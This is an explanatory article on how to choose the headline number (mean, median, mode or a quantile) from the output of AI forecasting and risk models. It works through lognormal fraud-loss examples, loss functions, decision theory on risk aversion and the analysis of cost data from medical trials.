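# Mean, median or quantile: choosing the headline number of an AI forecasting model

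## What a forecasting model outputs, and the numbers that can summarise it

An AI forecasting model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about the present into an estimate of something unknown, such as the year in which AI systems will do nearly all the work of AI research, or the amount of money criminals will steal with the help of AI next year. Modellers are unsure of their assumptions, so they usually give each input a range of possible values, with a probability for each value. The model then returns an output distribution, which is the full set of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Readers usually remember only the headline statistic, the single number presented first. The modeller can choose from several candidates for that number, and they can differ widely.

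In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, the statistician Tilmann Gneiting (2009) argues that forecasts should be distributions, but acknowledges that people still use single numbers because of decision-making needs, reporting rules and habit. A single number is ambiguous unless the forecaster says which statistic it is. Gneiting quotes a warning from the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams that if forecasters are asked simply for their "best prediction", some will give a mean and others a median, a mode or some other quantile, while the people who use the forecast sometimes assume it is a mean.

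### From inputs to a list of outcomes

Most modellers get their output distribution by Monte Carlo simulation. JCGM (2008), the joint committee that writes the international guides on measurement uncertainty, describes a procedure in which the modeller first chooses a number of trials. For each trial, a computer draws one value of every input at random from the inputs' distributions and computes the model's result. It then sorts the results from smallest to largest. The sorted list represents the output distribution, and any summary number is calculated from it.

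METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows the procedure on a small scale. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its model has eight parameters, including how fast returns to research diminish. Each draw takes parameter values from triangular distributions, which rise in a straight line to a peak and then fall in a straight line to zero. The equations use these values to calculate one possible future, including the year in which AI passes 99% automation of AI research. That year varies from draw to draw, and the headline number is the median, which falls in 2032.

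Risk models work the same way, but they estimate money or harm instead of dates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted attacks, with estimates of the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they cause. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the uncertainty comes from distributions the modellers fit to experts' judgements. They then sample from these to get a distribution over the overall risk.

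Suppose a computer runs the model 10,000 times, as in the Monte Carlo summary in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The mean, or expected value, is the sum of the results divided by 10,000. In general, it is the average of all outcomes, weighted by probability. The median is the middle value when the results are sorted from lowest to highest, and the outcome is as likely to exceed it as to fall below it. A quantile, or percentile, is the value at any chosen position in the sorted list. The median is the 50th percentile, and the 95th percentile, 9,500 places up the list, has 95% of the probability below it. The mode is the most likely value, where the results are most densely clustered. It is more awkward to compute than the others because the analyst first has to group the runs into bins, and the answer shifts a little with the width of the bins.

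*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) works through a scenario in which poisoned data biases a ranking algorithm. The same 1,000 runs give an expected annual loss of $55,884, a 10th percentile of $30,743 and a 90th percentile of $87,879, and each figure is a correct summary of the results.

### A fraud loss with a long right tail

Suppose a firm wants to know what AI-enabled fraud (cloned voices, forged invoices, a fake video call from the finance director) will cost it next year, and its model returns a lognormal distribution with a median of $10 million. The figures are made up, but analysts do use lognormals for such losses. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a paper on the risk from software vulnerabilities, proposes one for the loss per incident and sets its parameters from published medians and 95th percentiles. It also notes that the lognormal captures the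 rightward skew of cyber losses but understates the extreme tail, so the gaps between the summary figures below may well be too small.

A loss is lognormal if its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve. Write m for the median and s for the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the loss. Each simulated loss is then

loss = m × e^(sZ),

where Z is a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Start with m = 10 (in millions of dollars) and s = 1. A draw one standard deviation above the centre gives a loss of 27.2, and a draw one standard deviation below gives 3.7. The two draws are equally likely, yet the high one adds 17.2 to the median and the low one takes away only 6.3. That lopsidedness is what drives the statistics apart.

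Ninety per cent of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so the 5th percentile of the loss is 10 × e^(−1.645) = 1.9 and the 95th is 10 × e^(1.645) = 51.8. An analyst who has only a published median and 95th percentile can calculate s as ln(51.8/10)/1.645 = 1.

The mean is m times the average of e^(sZ) over the bell curve. The curve's height at z is proportional to e^(−z²/2), and e^(sz) × e^(−z²/2) equals e^(s²/2) × e^(−(z−s)²/2). The last factor is the same bell curve moved s to the right, which has the same area under it, so the average is e^(s²/2) and the mean is m × e^(s²/2), or $16.5 million.

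The mode is the loss at which probability density in dollars, or probability per dollar, is highest. An equal step in the logarithm covers more dollars at a high loss than at a low one, so converting the bell curve to a density in dollars means dividing it by the loss. This moves the peak down to m × e^(−s²), or $3.7 million.

So the firm can describe the same forecast by saying that its most likely loss is $3.7 million, that it has an even chance of losing more than $10 million, or that its expected loss is $16.5 million. Now suppose the firm is less certain, with the same median but s = 2.

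| Statistic | Formula | s = 1 ($m) | s = 2 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | m × e^(−s²) | 3.7 | 0.18 |
| Median | m | 10 | 10 |
| Mean | m × e^(s²/2) | 16.5 | 73.9 |
| 5th percentile | m × e^(−1.645s) | 1.9 | 0.37 |
| 95th percentile | m × e^(1.645s) | 51.8 | 268 |

The chance of losing more than $10 million is still one half, but the mean has more than quadrupled and the mode has fallen to about a twentieth of its previous value.

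The loss falls below the mean when sZ is less than s²/2, that is, when Z is less than s/2. The probability of this is Φ(s/2), where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. The mean is therefore at the 69th percentile when s = 1 and at the 84th when s = 2. The firm with s = 2 would have an 84% chance of losing less than its "expected" loss, which can mislead anyone who reads "expected" in its everyday sense.

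### Adding up and changing units

People add a headline number to other numbers or convert it into other units, and the mean and the median differ in how reliable they are under each operation.

The mean of a total is the sum of the means of its parts, whether or not the parts are independent. Medians generally do not add in this way. Suppose a firm runs two payment systems, and each independently has a 40% chance of a $10 million fraud this year and otherwise loses nothing. The median loss on each system is zero, because no loss is the more likely outcome. But the chance that neither system has a fraud is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the median loss for the whole firm is $10 million. The mean loss is $4 million on each system and $8 million for the firm.

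With many items the discrepancy gets worse. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms like the one in the running example (s = 1), with independent losses. The medians sum to $1 billion and the means to $1.65 billion. The standard deviation of the total is about $216 million, so $1 billion lies three standard deviations below the mean, and an insurer that budgeted the sum of the medians would almost certainly run out of money. If instead a single new fraud tool drove every firm's losses up and down in perfect step, the median total would equal the sum of the medians, $1 billion. The mean total would be $1.65 billion in either case.

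The median is more reliable than the mean when units change. Both convert correctly under a linear change, such as dollars to euros at a fixed rate, but under a non-linear change the mean generally does not. Suppose a forecaster thinks that some AI capability doubles every 3, 6 or 12 months, with equal probability. The mean doubling time is 7 months and the median is 6. A colleague holds the same view but expresses it as 4, 2 or 1 doublings per year. Her mean is 2.33 doublings a year, or one every 5.1 months, and her median is 2 a year, or one every 6 months. The medians match, but the means differ by almost two months even though the two forecasts are the same.

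The median holds because it depends only on order. Any increasing change of scale leaves the simulated results in the same sequence, so the one in the middle stays in the middle, and every other quantile keeps its place too. (Going from months per doubling to doublings per year reverses the sequence, which swaps the 10th percentile with the 90th but still leaves the median where it was.)

In the fraud example, the mean loss is $16.5 million, but averaging the logarithms of the losses and converting back gives $10 million. The mode also changes with the scale. Its value is $3.7 million on an ordinary axis and $10 million on a logarithmic one, where the forecast is a bell curve. "The most likely loss" therefore depends on the axis of the chart, which is a serious defect in a headline number.

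A figure that others will sum should be a mean, and one that others will convert is safer as a median. The right number for a particular decision depends instead on the loss function, which assigns a penalty to each error based on its size and direction.

### Running the model once at central values

Instead of making thousands of random draws, the modeller can run the model once with every input fixed at its own central value, usually its median. This plug-in run produces a single number and no distribution. Although the number looks like a summary of the output distribution, it can match the median of the simulations, their mean, or neither.

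A plug-in run with every input at its median matches the simulated median when the model only multiplies lognormal inputs together. Suppose the fraud loss is the number of successful frauds (median 20, log standard deviation 0.6) times the average loss per fraud (median $500,000, log standard deviation 0.8), and the two are independent. The squares of the log standard deviations add, and 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the loss has the same distribution as in the running example. A plug-in run at the medians gives 20 × $500,000 = $10 million, the simulated median. A run at the input means, 23.9 frauds of $689,000 each, gives the simulated mean of $16.5 million. The match with the mean depends on the inputs being independent. If better tools raise the number and size of frauds together, with a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms, the true mean rises to $21 million but the results of both plug-in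 runs do not change.

In some other models, plugging in the median or mean of each input gives neither the median nor the mean of the forecast. Suppose an AI milestone needs both a large enough supply of chips and a research breakthrough, and each is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten years, independently of the other. Each input has a median and mean of 5 years, so the plug-in run gives 5 years. But the chance that both have arrived by year t is (t/10)², which is only one in four at 5 years and reaches one half at 7.1 years. The forecast therefore has a median of 7.1 years, and its mean is 6.7 years. The plug-in answer is the 25th percentile of the forecast, about two years earlier than the median, even though neither input is skewed.

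According to JCGM, running a model with each input set to its mean gives a valid estimate of the output mean if the model is linear in its inputs. If the model is non-linear, the average of the simulations generally differs from the model's output at the best estimates of its inputs. AI timeline models are highly non-linear, and AI Futures Project warns in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the arrival date calculated from median parameters sometimes differs significantly from the median of the simulations.

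Even a linear model can give a misleading total if its inputs are modes. In *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimates the cost of a fleet of 32 drones by adding the costs of seven parts. The most likely costs add up to $77 million per aircraft, or $2.47 billion for the fleet. When GAO simulated the same costs with their ranges, the median was $2.61 billion, and the chance of spending $2.47 billion or less was about 15%. The mean of a triangular distribution is the average of its minimum, mode and maximum, and adding the means of the parts gives $2.63 billion for the fleet. Software accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gap between that total and $2.47 billion, because its most likely cost was $35.5 million per aircraft within a range from $32.3 million to $52.5 million. *How To Make Your Cost Estimate* (2020), from the cost estimators'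 professional association ICEAA, teaches that for space and other high-technology projects a sum of most likely costs is almost certainly too low.

Evidence from medicine is mixed on how much it matters whether a model is run once at the mean inputs or simulated many times. Thom (2022), in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Analysis of a Simple Markov Model*, cites the British appraisal of the drug rivaroxaban for artery disease. A single run at the mean inputs gave a cost of £16,602 for each extra year of life in full health, while the simulations gave £8,138. Thom then built a simple model of two treatments and tested it under 10,000 different sets of assumptions. The single run and the simulations differed on which treatment was worth the money in only about 2% to 7% of them. This gives some support to the single-run shortcut, though Thom regards the model as about as simple as such a model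 can be and thinks the shortcut could well do worse in realistic ones.

### When the choice makes no difference

If the output distribution is symmetric, with a single peak and a mean that exists, then the mean, median and mode are equal, and a modeller can report any of them. JCGM point out that some distributions have no mean. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, a symmetric curve with tails so heavy that the average of the simulations never converges. If the distribution has two peaks, because a milestone will come either very soon or after a long stall, the mean and median may both fall in years when the milestone is unlikely to arrive.

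Mild skew hardly matters either. With s = 0.1, the fraud forecast has a mode of $9.9 million and a mean of $10.05 million, both close to the median of $10 million. The choice becomes important when the skew is large, as it often is in forecasts about AI. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave his own estimate of when an AI could take over all of an AI developer's coding. His median was 2032.5. His 10th percentile, 2027.5, was five years earlier, and his 90th, 2085, was more than fifty years later. The project has since updated its forecasts.

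## Working out which number a decision needs

Lifland's three dates run from mid-2027 to 2085. Which one someone should plan around depends on how much harm a wrong date would do them, so choosing the statistic starts with the loss function. The decision maker assigns a loss to each combination of chosen number and actual outcome, then picks the number with the lowest expected loss, which statisticians call the Bayes rule. With a simulated forecast, this requires no theory. The analyst takes a candidate number, calculates its loss against each of the 10,000 results, averages those losses, and repeats this for other candidates to find the one with the lowest average.

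### Finding out what errors cost

Few people can state a loss function when asked. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) describes how Australia's Bureau of Meteorology dealt with this. The bureau asked its meteorologists for a single figure for each day's maximum temperature, but had no policy on which statistic that figure should be. A team there looked for a suitable loss function, starting from anecdotes about how the public reacted to errors. People seemed content with an error of about 1°C and unhappy with one of 4°C or 5°C, while an error of 9°C hurt the bureau's reputation hardly more than one of 8°C.

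The team turned this into two preferences. Five errors of 1°C are better than four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, and an error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast is better than an error of 8°C followed by one of 4°C. The average absolute error conflicts with the first preference, since it is 1 for the five small errors and 0.8 for the set with one large error. The average squared error conflicts with the second, since it is 40.5 for the preferred pair and 40 for the other. The team settled on Huber loss, which fits both preferences. It grows with the square of the error up to a limit, here 3°C, and linearly beyond it. The best forecast under Huber loss is a compromise between the median and the mean, and the far tails of the distribution do not affect it.

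An agency preparing for automated AI research could likewise ask whether it would rather be two years late once or one year late twice. If it has no preference, the harm from being late grows in proportion to the delay. If it would much rather have the two short delays, the harm grows faster than the delay.

### Four penalties and the numbers they lead to

Write x for the chosen number and Y for the outcome.

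If the penalty is the squared error, (x − Y)², the best choice of x is the mean of Y, μ. The expected penalty is the variance of Y plus (x − μ)², because deviations from the mean average out to zero and the cross term disappears. The variance doesn't depend on x, so the expected penalty is smallest when x = μ. An error of 10 is penalized a hundred times as much as an error of 1, so a few extreme outcomes can move the best choice a long way.

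If the cost is the absolute error, |x − Y|, the best choice is the median. Raising x by one dollar adds a dollar to the cost if the outcome is below x and subtracts a dollar if it is above. Raising x therefore lowers the expected cost as long as more than half the probability lies above it. How far the outcomes are from x doesn't matter.

Now let each unit by which x is too high cost a, and each unit by which it is too low cost b. Write F(x) for the probability that the outcome falls below x. Raising x by one unit costs a with probability F(x) and saves b with probability 1 − F(x), and these balance when

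F(x) = b / (a + b).

The best choice is the quantile at that level, and equal costs give the median again.

The last penalty is all-or-nothing. It is zero if x is within some small distance c of the outcome, and one otherwise. Gneiting explains that the best x is the centre of the window of width 2c that holds the most probability, and that it approaches the mode as c shrinks. Few real decisions have this kind of penalty. One that does is an office sweepstake on a date, where a guess that is off by a month wins nothing, the same as one that is off by a decade. Gneiting also mentions a proposal to count a prediction of a patient's survival time as correct if it is within a factor of two. This is an all-or-nothing penalty on a logarithmic scale, and for a lognormal forecast the best x is the median.

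The fraud forecast from the previous section, with a median of $10 million and s = 1, gives a different answer under each penalty.

| Cost of error | Statistic to use | Fraud example ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 16.5 |
| Absolute error | Median | 10 |
| Each dollar too low costs three times a dollar too high | 75th percentile | 19.6 |
| All or nothing, narrow window | Mode | 3.7 |

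Two forecasters have the same information. The one who forecasts $10 million will miss by $11.3 million on average, and the one who forecasts $16.5 million will miss by $12.6 million. The second forecaster does better on root-mean-square error, with $21.6 million compared with $22.6 million for the first.

### When lateness costs more than earliness

Suppose an agency has to choose a date by which it will be ready for some AI milestone. Each year of being unready costs nine times as much as a year of being ready too early, when staff sit idle and equipment ages. Lateness is the more expensive error, so a = 9, b = 1 and F(x) = 1/10. The agency should prepare for the 10th percentile of the arrival date, which in Lifland's forecast is mid-2027, five years before his median. For a university deciding when to close its programming degree, each year too early might be nine times as bad as a year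 too late. It would use the 90th percentile of the same forecast, which is 2085.

Suppose the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten years, and count each year of early readiness as a loss of 1 and each year of late readiness as a loss of 9. Being ready after x years then has an expected loss of 9x²/20 + (10 − x)²/20. This is 4.5 at one year (the 10th percentile) and 12.5 at five years (the median). Being ready immediately has an expected loss of 5, so planning for the median is a much worse mistake than rushing.

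A rough guess at the ratio is usually enough. If unreadiness is in fact only four times as bad, the best date is two years away, with an expected loss of 4. An agency that had chosen one year would have an expected loss of 4.25.

The rule assumes that the fifth year of being unready does as much damage as the first. If most of the damage comes as soon as the milestone arrives, the agency's problem is closer to all-or-nothing. If the damage compounds, the agency should prepare for a date earlier than the 10th percentile.

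Operations researchers know this calculation as the newsvendor problem. A vendor buys newspapers at $1, sells them at $4 and throws away any left over. An unsold paper costs $1 and a missed sale costs $3 in profit, so the vendor should stock the 75th percentile of demand. A bank can decide how many fraud investigators to hire in the same way. If an idle investigator costs $100,000 a year and each missing investigator lets through $900,000 of fraud, the bank should staff for the 90th percentile of the workload.

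### Decisions that turn on a line

Some decisions depend only on whether the outcome exceeds a threshold. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) imagine a bettor, Quinn, who can stake a fixed sum on this happening. He collects a fixed prize if it does and loses his stake if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking when the probability of exceeding the threshold is greater than the stake divided by the prize. With a $1 stake and a $10 prize, that probability must be above 10%, which means the 90th percentile of his forecast must be above the threshold.

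Protection against a fixed loss works the same way. Suppose the firm in the fraud example will breach the terms of a bank loan if it loses more than $50 million. The breach would cost it another $10 million, and it can buy a waiver in advance for $1 million. It should buy the waiver if the chance of losing more than $50 million is above 10%. That chance is 5.4% when s = 1 and 21% when s = 2, so it should buy the waiver only in the second case.

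The median is $10 million in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this. The mean is not much better. When s = 2, it is $73.9 million, well over the line, although the firm will probably stay under it. For this kind of decision, the headline number should be the probability of crossing the line.

### Payoffs in proportion to the outcome

Ehm and colleagues contrast Quinn with an investor, Eve, who pays a fixed price for a company's unknown future proceeds. Her average gain is the mean proceeds minus the price, so she should invest whenever the mean exceeds the price. Each dollar counts the same for her whether the proceeds are low or high. Budget totals need means for the same reason.

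Suppose the fraud firm can pay $4 million for a system that cuts any loss by 30%. The system is worth buying if the firm uses the mean loss of $16.5 million, which implies a saving of $4.9 million a year, but not if it uses the median, which implies a saving of $3 million. In any single year the firm will probably lose money on the purchase, because the system pays for itself only when the loss would have been above $13.3 million, which happens 39% of the time. Over many years with the same risks, though, the firm will end up richer if it buys the system than if it doesn't.

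The mean is the right number only if the payoff is linear over the whole range of outcomes, and in practice it often isn't. In an example from Ehm and colleagues, Eve pays tax at 50% on her profits and gets no relief for her losses, so losses weigh twice as much as gains. If her proceeds had the same distribution as the fraud loss, she should pay less than $13 million for them, although their mean is $16.5 million. Taggart considers investments whose profits and losses are both capped. The right number for these is again a compromise, this time between a quantile and a mean-like statistic.

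Bankruptcy also caps a firm's losses. Suppose the fraud firm has only $50 million to lose. With s = 2, its own share of the mean loss is about $19 million, and the remaining $55 million falls on its customers and creditors. The firm's directors and a regulator could both reason correctly from the mean of the same model, but the regulator, who counts the whole loss, would get a number almost four times as large.

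### Many bets or one

The mean can look absurd as a guide to a single gamble. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay on the website utilitarianism.net, compares a charity that saves one life for certain with one that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves 10 lives on average, but its median is zero because a donor who picks it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

The usual defence of the mean is that such gambles come in large numbers. Suppose 100 donors each back a different, independent long shot of this kind. The mean and median totals are then both 1,000 lives. The median is 1,000 because the chance that every bet fails is 0.99^100, or 37%, and the chance of at most one success is 74%. With fewer than 69 bets, the median is still zero. With 10,000 bets, there will be about 100 successes, give or take 10, so the mean describes the likely outcome fairly well.

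This depends on the bets being independent. If all 100 bets succeed or fail together, the mean total is still 1,000, but the total is 100,000 with a probability of 1% and zero otherwise. The median total is then zero however many bets there are.

Most portfolios are somewhere in between. Suppose that 100 projects can succeed only if AI development takes a certain course, which has a 10% chance, and that each project then has an independent 10% chance of success. Each project still has a 1% chance of success overall. But there is a 90% chance that they all fail, and funding a million more projects that depend on the same course would not reduce it.

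AI bets are independent to the extent that they fail for separate reasons. Whether one experiment works, or one researcher turns out to be good, probably has little to do with the next grant. But the date when advanced AI arrives affects all the grants, and so does whether safety methods that work on today's systems will work on later ones. A hundred grants that can succeed only if advanced AI is at least ten years away are mostly one bet on that timing. Losses can also share a cause, as with the insurer whose 100 firms were all exposed to one fraud tool.

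A modeller can account for inputs that projects share by drawing each one once per simulated future and using that value for every project. A small funder that cares about the total across all funders can include other funders' bets in its portfolio, but the bets in this larger portfolio are no more independent of each other.

### Objections to the mean for one-off choices

Some philosophers deny that the average should settle a choice even in principle. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip between nothing and $100. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something.

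Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, people should maximise their average utility, where utility measures how much they value each outcome. Alice is easy to explain this way because money is worth less to her once she has her ticket. Bob has to be explained in the same way, and Buchak thinks that explanation is wrong about him.

She proposes to value a gamble with two outcomes at the value of the worse outcome plus r(p) times the possible gain, where p is the probability of the gain and the function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², someone who values every extra dollar equally will pay only $25 for the coin flip. The same person would value the 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives at 1,000 × 0.0001, or a tenth of a life, and so would choose to save one life for certain.

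Buchak supports this with common preferences that expected utility theory cannot easily explain. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. They also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Removing the 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the second pair gives the first pair, so no assignment of utilities can produce both preferences.

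She also cites a result by Matthew Rabin, another economist. If someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however wealthy they were, and only because each extra dollar matters less to them than the last, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, and hardly anyone is that cautious.

Defenders of expected utility have two main replies. Pettigrew (2015) argues that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that Buchak's theory makes little difference in practice, because people face many risky choices over a lifetime and rational people judge the series as a whole.

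The charity example supports Thoma's point. Someone with r(p) = p² refuses one long shot, but under the same formula a package of 12 independent long shots is worth about 12.9 lives, more than the 12 that the safe charity would save.

That example favours the long shot, though, because the long shot is ten times better on average. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101, a gamble that is only 1% better on average. An expected utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of the number cured prefers the gamble only after more than 2,540 repetitions, and one with logarithmic utility needs 5,060. With some utility functions, the maximiser never prefers the gamble, however often it is repeated.

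For Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², Wilkinson gives 11 repetitions, but this looks like a mistake. By Buchak's formula, 11 of these gambles are worth about 1.1 cures, while the sure option gives 11. Under a normal approximation, the gambles become the better choice at around 320,000 repetitions.

Wilkinson proves that a long enough run of other risky choices usually has the same effect as repetition. He also shows that, however long the run, a choice can have stakes so high that the run doesn't have this effect. His examples include Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons. A government deciding whether to halt the development of a technology would be in a similar position, so the long-run argument is weakest for some of the largest decisions that AI forecasts are meant to inform.

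A separate objection concerns very small probabilities. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with each extra toss. The mean prize is infinite, so someone who maximised expected money would pay any sum to play, yet would win $8 or less seven times out of eight. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 as a solution to the game.

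Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues for a similar position on the grounds that evidence is seldom fine-grained enough to determine the probability of a very unlikely outcome. This seems the stronger argument for a forecaster, because a mean that depends on such a probability is just as arbitrary.

Whether rounding very small probabilities down to zero is reasonable depends on what counts as one risk. A driver who ignores a one-in-a-million chance of death on each trip ends up ignoring a chance of about 5% over 50,000 trips. Rounding down also wouldn't help someone who dislikes the 1% gamble, because 1% is too large to round down.

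A modeller does not have to resolve any of this, and can report both the mean and the chance that the benefit is zero on one line. The mean remains the right input for anyone making many independent bets. People who reject it for a single choice can work from the probabilities, especially the chance of zero benefit.

### Telling forecasters which number to give

The link between penalties and statistics also matters to anyone who collects forecasts from other people. Gneiting argues that it makes no sense to ask for "a forecast" and then score the answers with whatever error measure is available. He illustrates this with three simulated forecasters who predict a volatile asset price that is usually small and occasionally large. The statistician knows exactly how the simulation generates the price and always gives the true mean. The optimist says 5 every day and the pessimist says 0.05. Their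 average errors over 100,000 days, where lower is better, were as follows.

| Error measure | Statistician | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5.07 | 22.73 | 7.61 |
| Absolute error | 0.97 | 4.35 | 0.96 |
| Absolute error as a share of the outcome | 258,000 | 1,396,000 | 14,000 |
| Absolute error as a share of the forecast | 0.97 | 0.87 | 19.24 |

The only forecaster with any knowledge comes first on just one of the four measures. She loses to the pessimist on absolute error because she gives the mean, while the median is the best forecast for that measure. In this simulation the median is less than half the mean. If she had given the median, her average absolute error would have been 0.86, the lowest of all.

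Measuring the error as a share of the outcome favours very low forecasts. A forecast that turns out too low can't be wrong by more than 100% of the outcome, while a forecast of 1 is wrong by 99,900% if the outcome is 0.001. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting collects, roughly half the respondents used this measure.

He gives two remedies. Whoever commissions the forecasts can announce the error measure in advance, so that forecasters can work out which number to report, or can ask for a specific statistic and score it with a measure under which that statistic is the best answer. Someone who asks AI researchers for the median date of a milestone should therefore score them on absolute error, and someone who wants expected losses should use squared error.

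Error measures suited to the same quantile can still rank two imperfect forecasters differently. Ehm and colleagues show that every such measure is a weighted mixture of Quinn's bets at different thresholds, and the ranking can depend on which thresholds get the most weight. They recommend plotting each forecaster's average score at every threshold, so that readers can look up the one that matters to them.

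Statisticians call a statistic elicitable if, under at least one error measure, only reporting it honestly gives the lowest expected penalty. The mean, the median and the other quantiles are elicitable, but some statistics are not.

No error measure always gives forecasters the lowest expected penalty for reporting the variance of their forecast. Suppose one forecaster is sure the outcome will be 0 and another is sure it will be 10, so both should report a variance of 0. A third gives each outcome an even chance and should report 25. For any report, her expected penalty is the average of the penalties the other two would expect. If 0 is the best report for both of them, it is also the best report for her, rather than 25.

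Gneiting shows that conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance, is not elicitable either. It is the average of the outcomes beyond some high quantile. For the fraud forecast with s = 1, the average loss in the worst 5% of years is $86 million. A risk manager might well want to see this figure, and the firm can easily calculate it from a model. But if two consultants offer competing figures, no error measure applied to those figures alone can reliably show which consultant has the better record. The firm would do better to ask both for their 95th and 99th percentiles and score those.

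## Why health economists insist on the mean cost

Medical costs are skewed like the fraud losses in the running example. Most patients cost a moderate amount, but a few cost far more because they have complications, need a second operation or stay in hospital for weeks. Health economists insist on the mean for these costs, although researchers commonly summarise skewed data with a median.

Health economists insist on the mean cost because somebody has to pay for all the patients. Thompson and Barber (2000), in *How should cost data in pragmatic randomised trials be analysed?*, point out that health planners need the total budget for treating everyone with a disease. Planners can estimate it by multiplying the mean cost per patient in a trial by the number of patients they expect to treat. Multiplying the median by that number doesn't give the total.

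Their main example is a trial of two operations for very heavy menstrual bleeding. Endometrial resection removes the lining of the womb, and hysterectomy removes the womb. The geometric mean in the table is the average of the logarithms of the costs, converted back to pounds, and the last row is calculated by subtraction.

| Cost per patient | Median | Geometric mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endometrial resection | £523 | £683 | £790 |
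| Abdominal hysterectomy | £1,053 | £1,100 | £1,110 |
| Saving from resection | £530 | £417 | £320 |

A hospital that gave 1,000 women a resection instead of a hysterectomy would save about £320,000. A planner who worked from the medians would expect to save £530,000, which is £210,000 too much. The errors in the two medians don't cancel, because resection costs are much more skewed. Their median is £267 below their mean, compared with £57 for hysterectomy.

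Thompson and Barber accept that other statistics have their uses. The median can describe a typical patient's cost, and a medical insurer may want to know the chance of an extreme bill.

### Tests that compare something else

Researchers running a trial also want to know whether a difference in costs could be due to chance. They usually report a P value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they found if the treatments did not really differ in cost. The standard method for comparing two means is the t test. Strictly speaking, it requires data that follow a bell curve, so under statistical guidelines, researchers with skewed data should take logarithms first or use a test based on ranks.

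Both alternatives change what the researchers are comparing. A t test on the logarithms compares geometric means. The Mann-Whitney test, the usual rank test, uses only each patient's position when both groups are sorted together by cost, so the most expensive patient has the same influence whether the bill was £5,000 or £500,000. Thompson and Barber explain that this test compares the two distributions overall, including their shapes, although many people read the result as a comparison of medians.

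These methods can even favour the more expensive treatment. Suppose treatment A always costs £1,000, while treatment B costs £500 for nine patients in ten and £10,000 for the tenth. B has the lower median (£500) and the lower geometric mean (£675), and a patient on B will usually cost less than a patient on A. But B's mean is £1,450, so a payer who switched everyone from A to B would spend 45% more.

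Thompson and Barber use a trial of treatments for back pain to show how the choice of test can change the conclusion. Over 12 months, patients in a community exercise programme cost £360 on average and patients under usual care from their general practitioner cost £508. A t test of the difference in means gave P = 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval for the saving of −£146 to £442. The Mann-Whitney test on the same data gave P = 0.02, which a reader would take as substantial evidence of a difference where the t test had found none. Both calculations are correct, but they test different things. The Mann-Whitney result suggests that the two groups' costs follow different distributions, while the trial is too small to show whether the total cost differs.

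Another trial, of care at home after a hysterectomy, compared geometric means and reported that home care cost significantly more (P < 0.01). Thompson and Barber ran a t test using the published means and standard deviations and got P = 0.1.

They think the t test copes well enough with skew in most realistic cases. Researchers can check it with a bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws patients at random from the trial's data and recalculates the difference in means each time. In the trial of the two operations, which had groups of 78 and 70 patients, the t test gave a range of £204 to £437 for the saving, and the bootstrap gave £192 to £426.

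### What researchers did, and what reviewers recommend

*Analysis and interpretation of cost data in randomised controlled trials* (Barber and Thompson, 1998) reviewed 45 trials from 1995 that had cost data for each patient. Forty reported mean or total costs, so most were already presenting the right number. The statistical tests were less satisfactory. Of the 24 trials that gave a P value for costs, nine used a t test or its extension to several groups, eight used rank-based tests, one used a t test on the logarithms of costs, two reported only regressions, and four did not name their test.

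Twenty of the 45 trial papers claimed a difference in costs without any statistical analysis. Barber and Thompson judged only 16 conclusions justified, even though they did not mark papers down for using the wrong test.

Barber and Thompson also wanted authors to show how much patients' costs varied. The standard deviation alone is a poor guide when costs are skewed. In one trial of oxygen treatment at home, the mean cost was $8,870 and the standard deviation was $11,580, so the usual range of two standard deviations either side of the mean would start at about −$14,000. They suggested also reporting the range that covers the middle half of patients, or the middle 95%.

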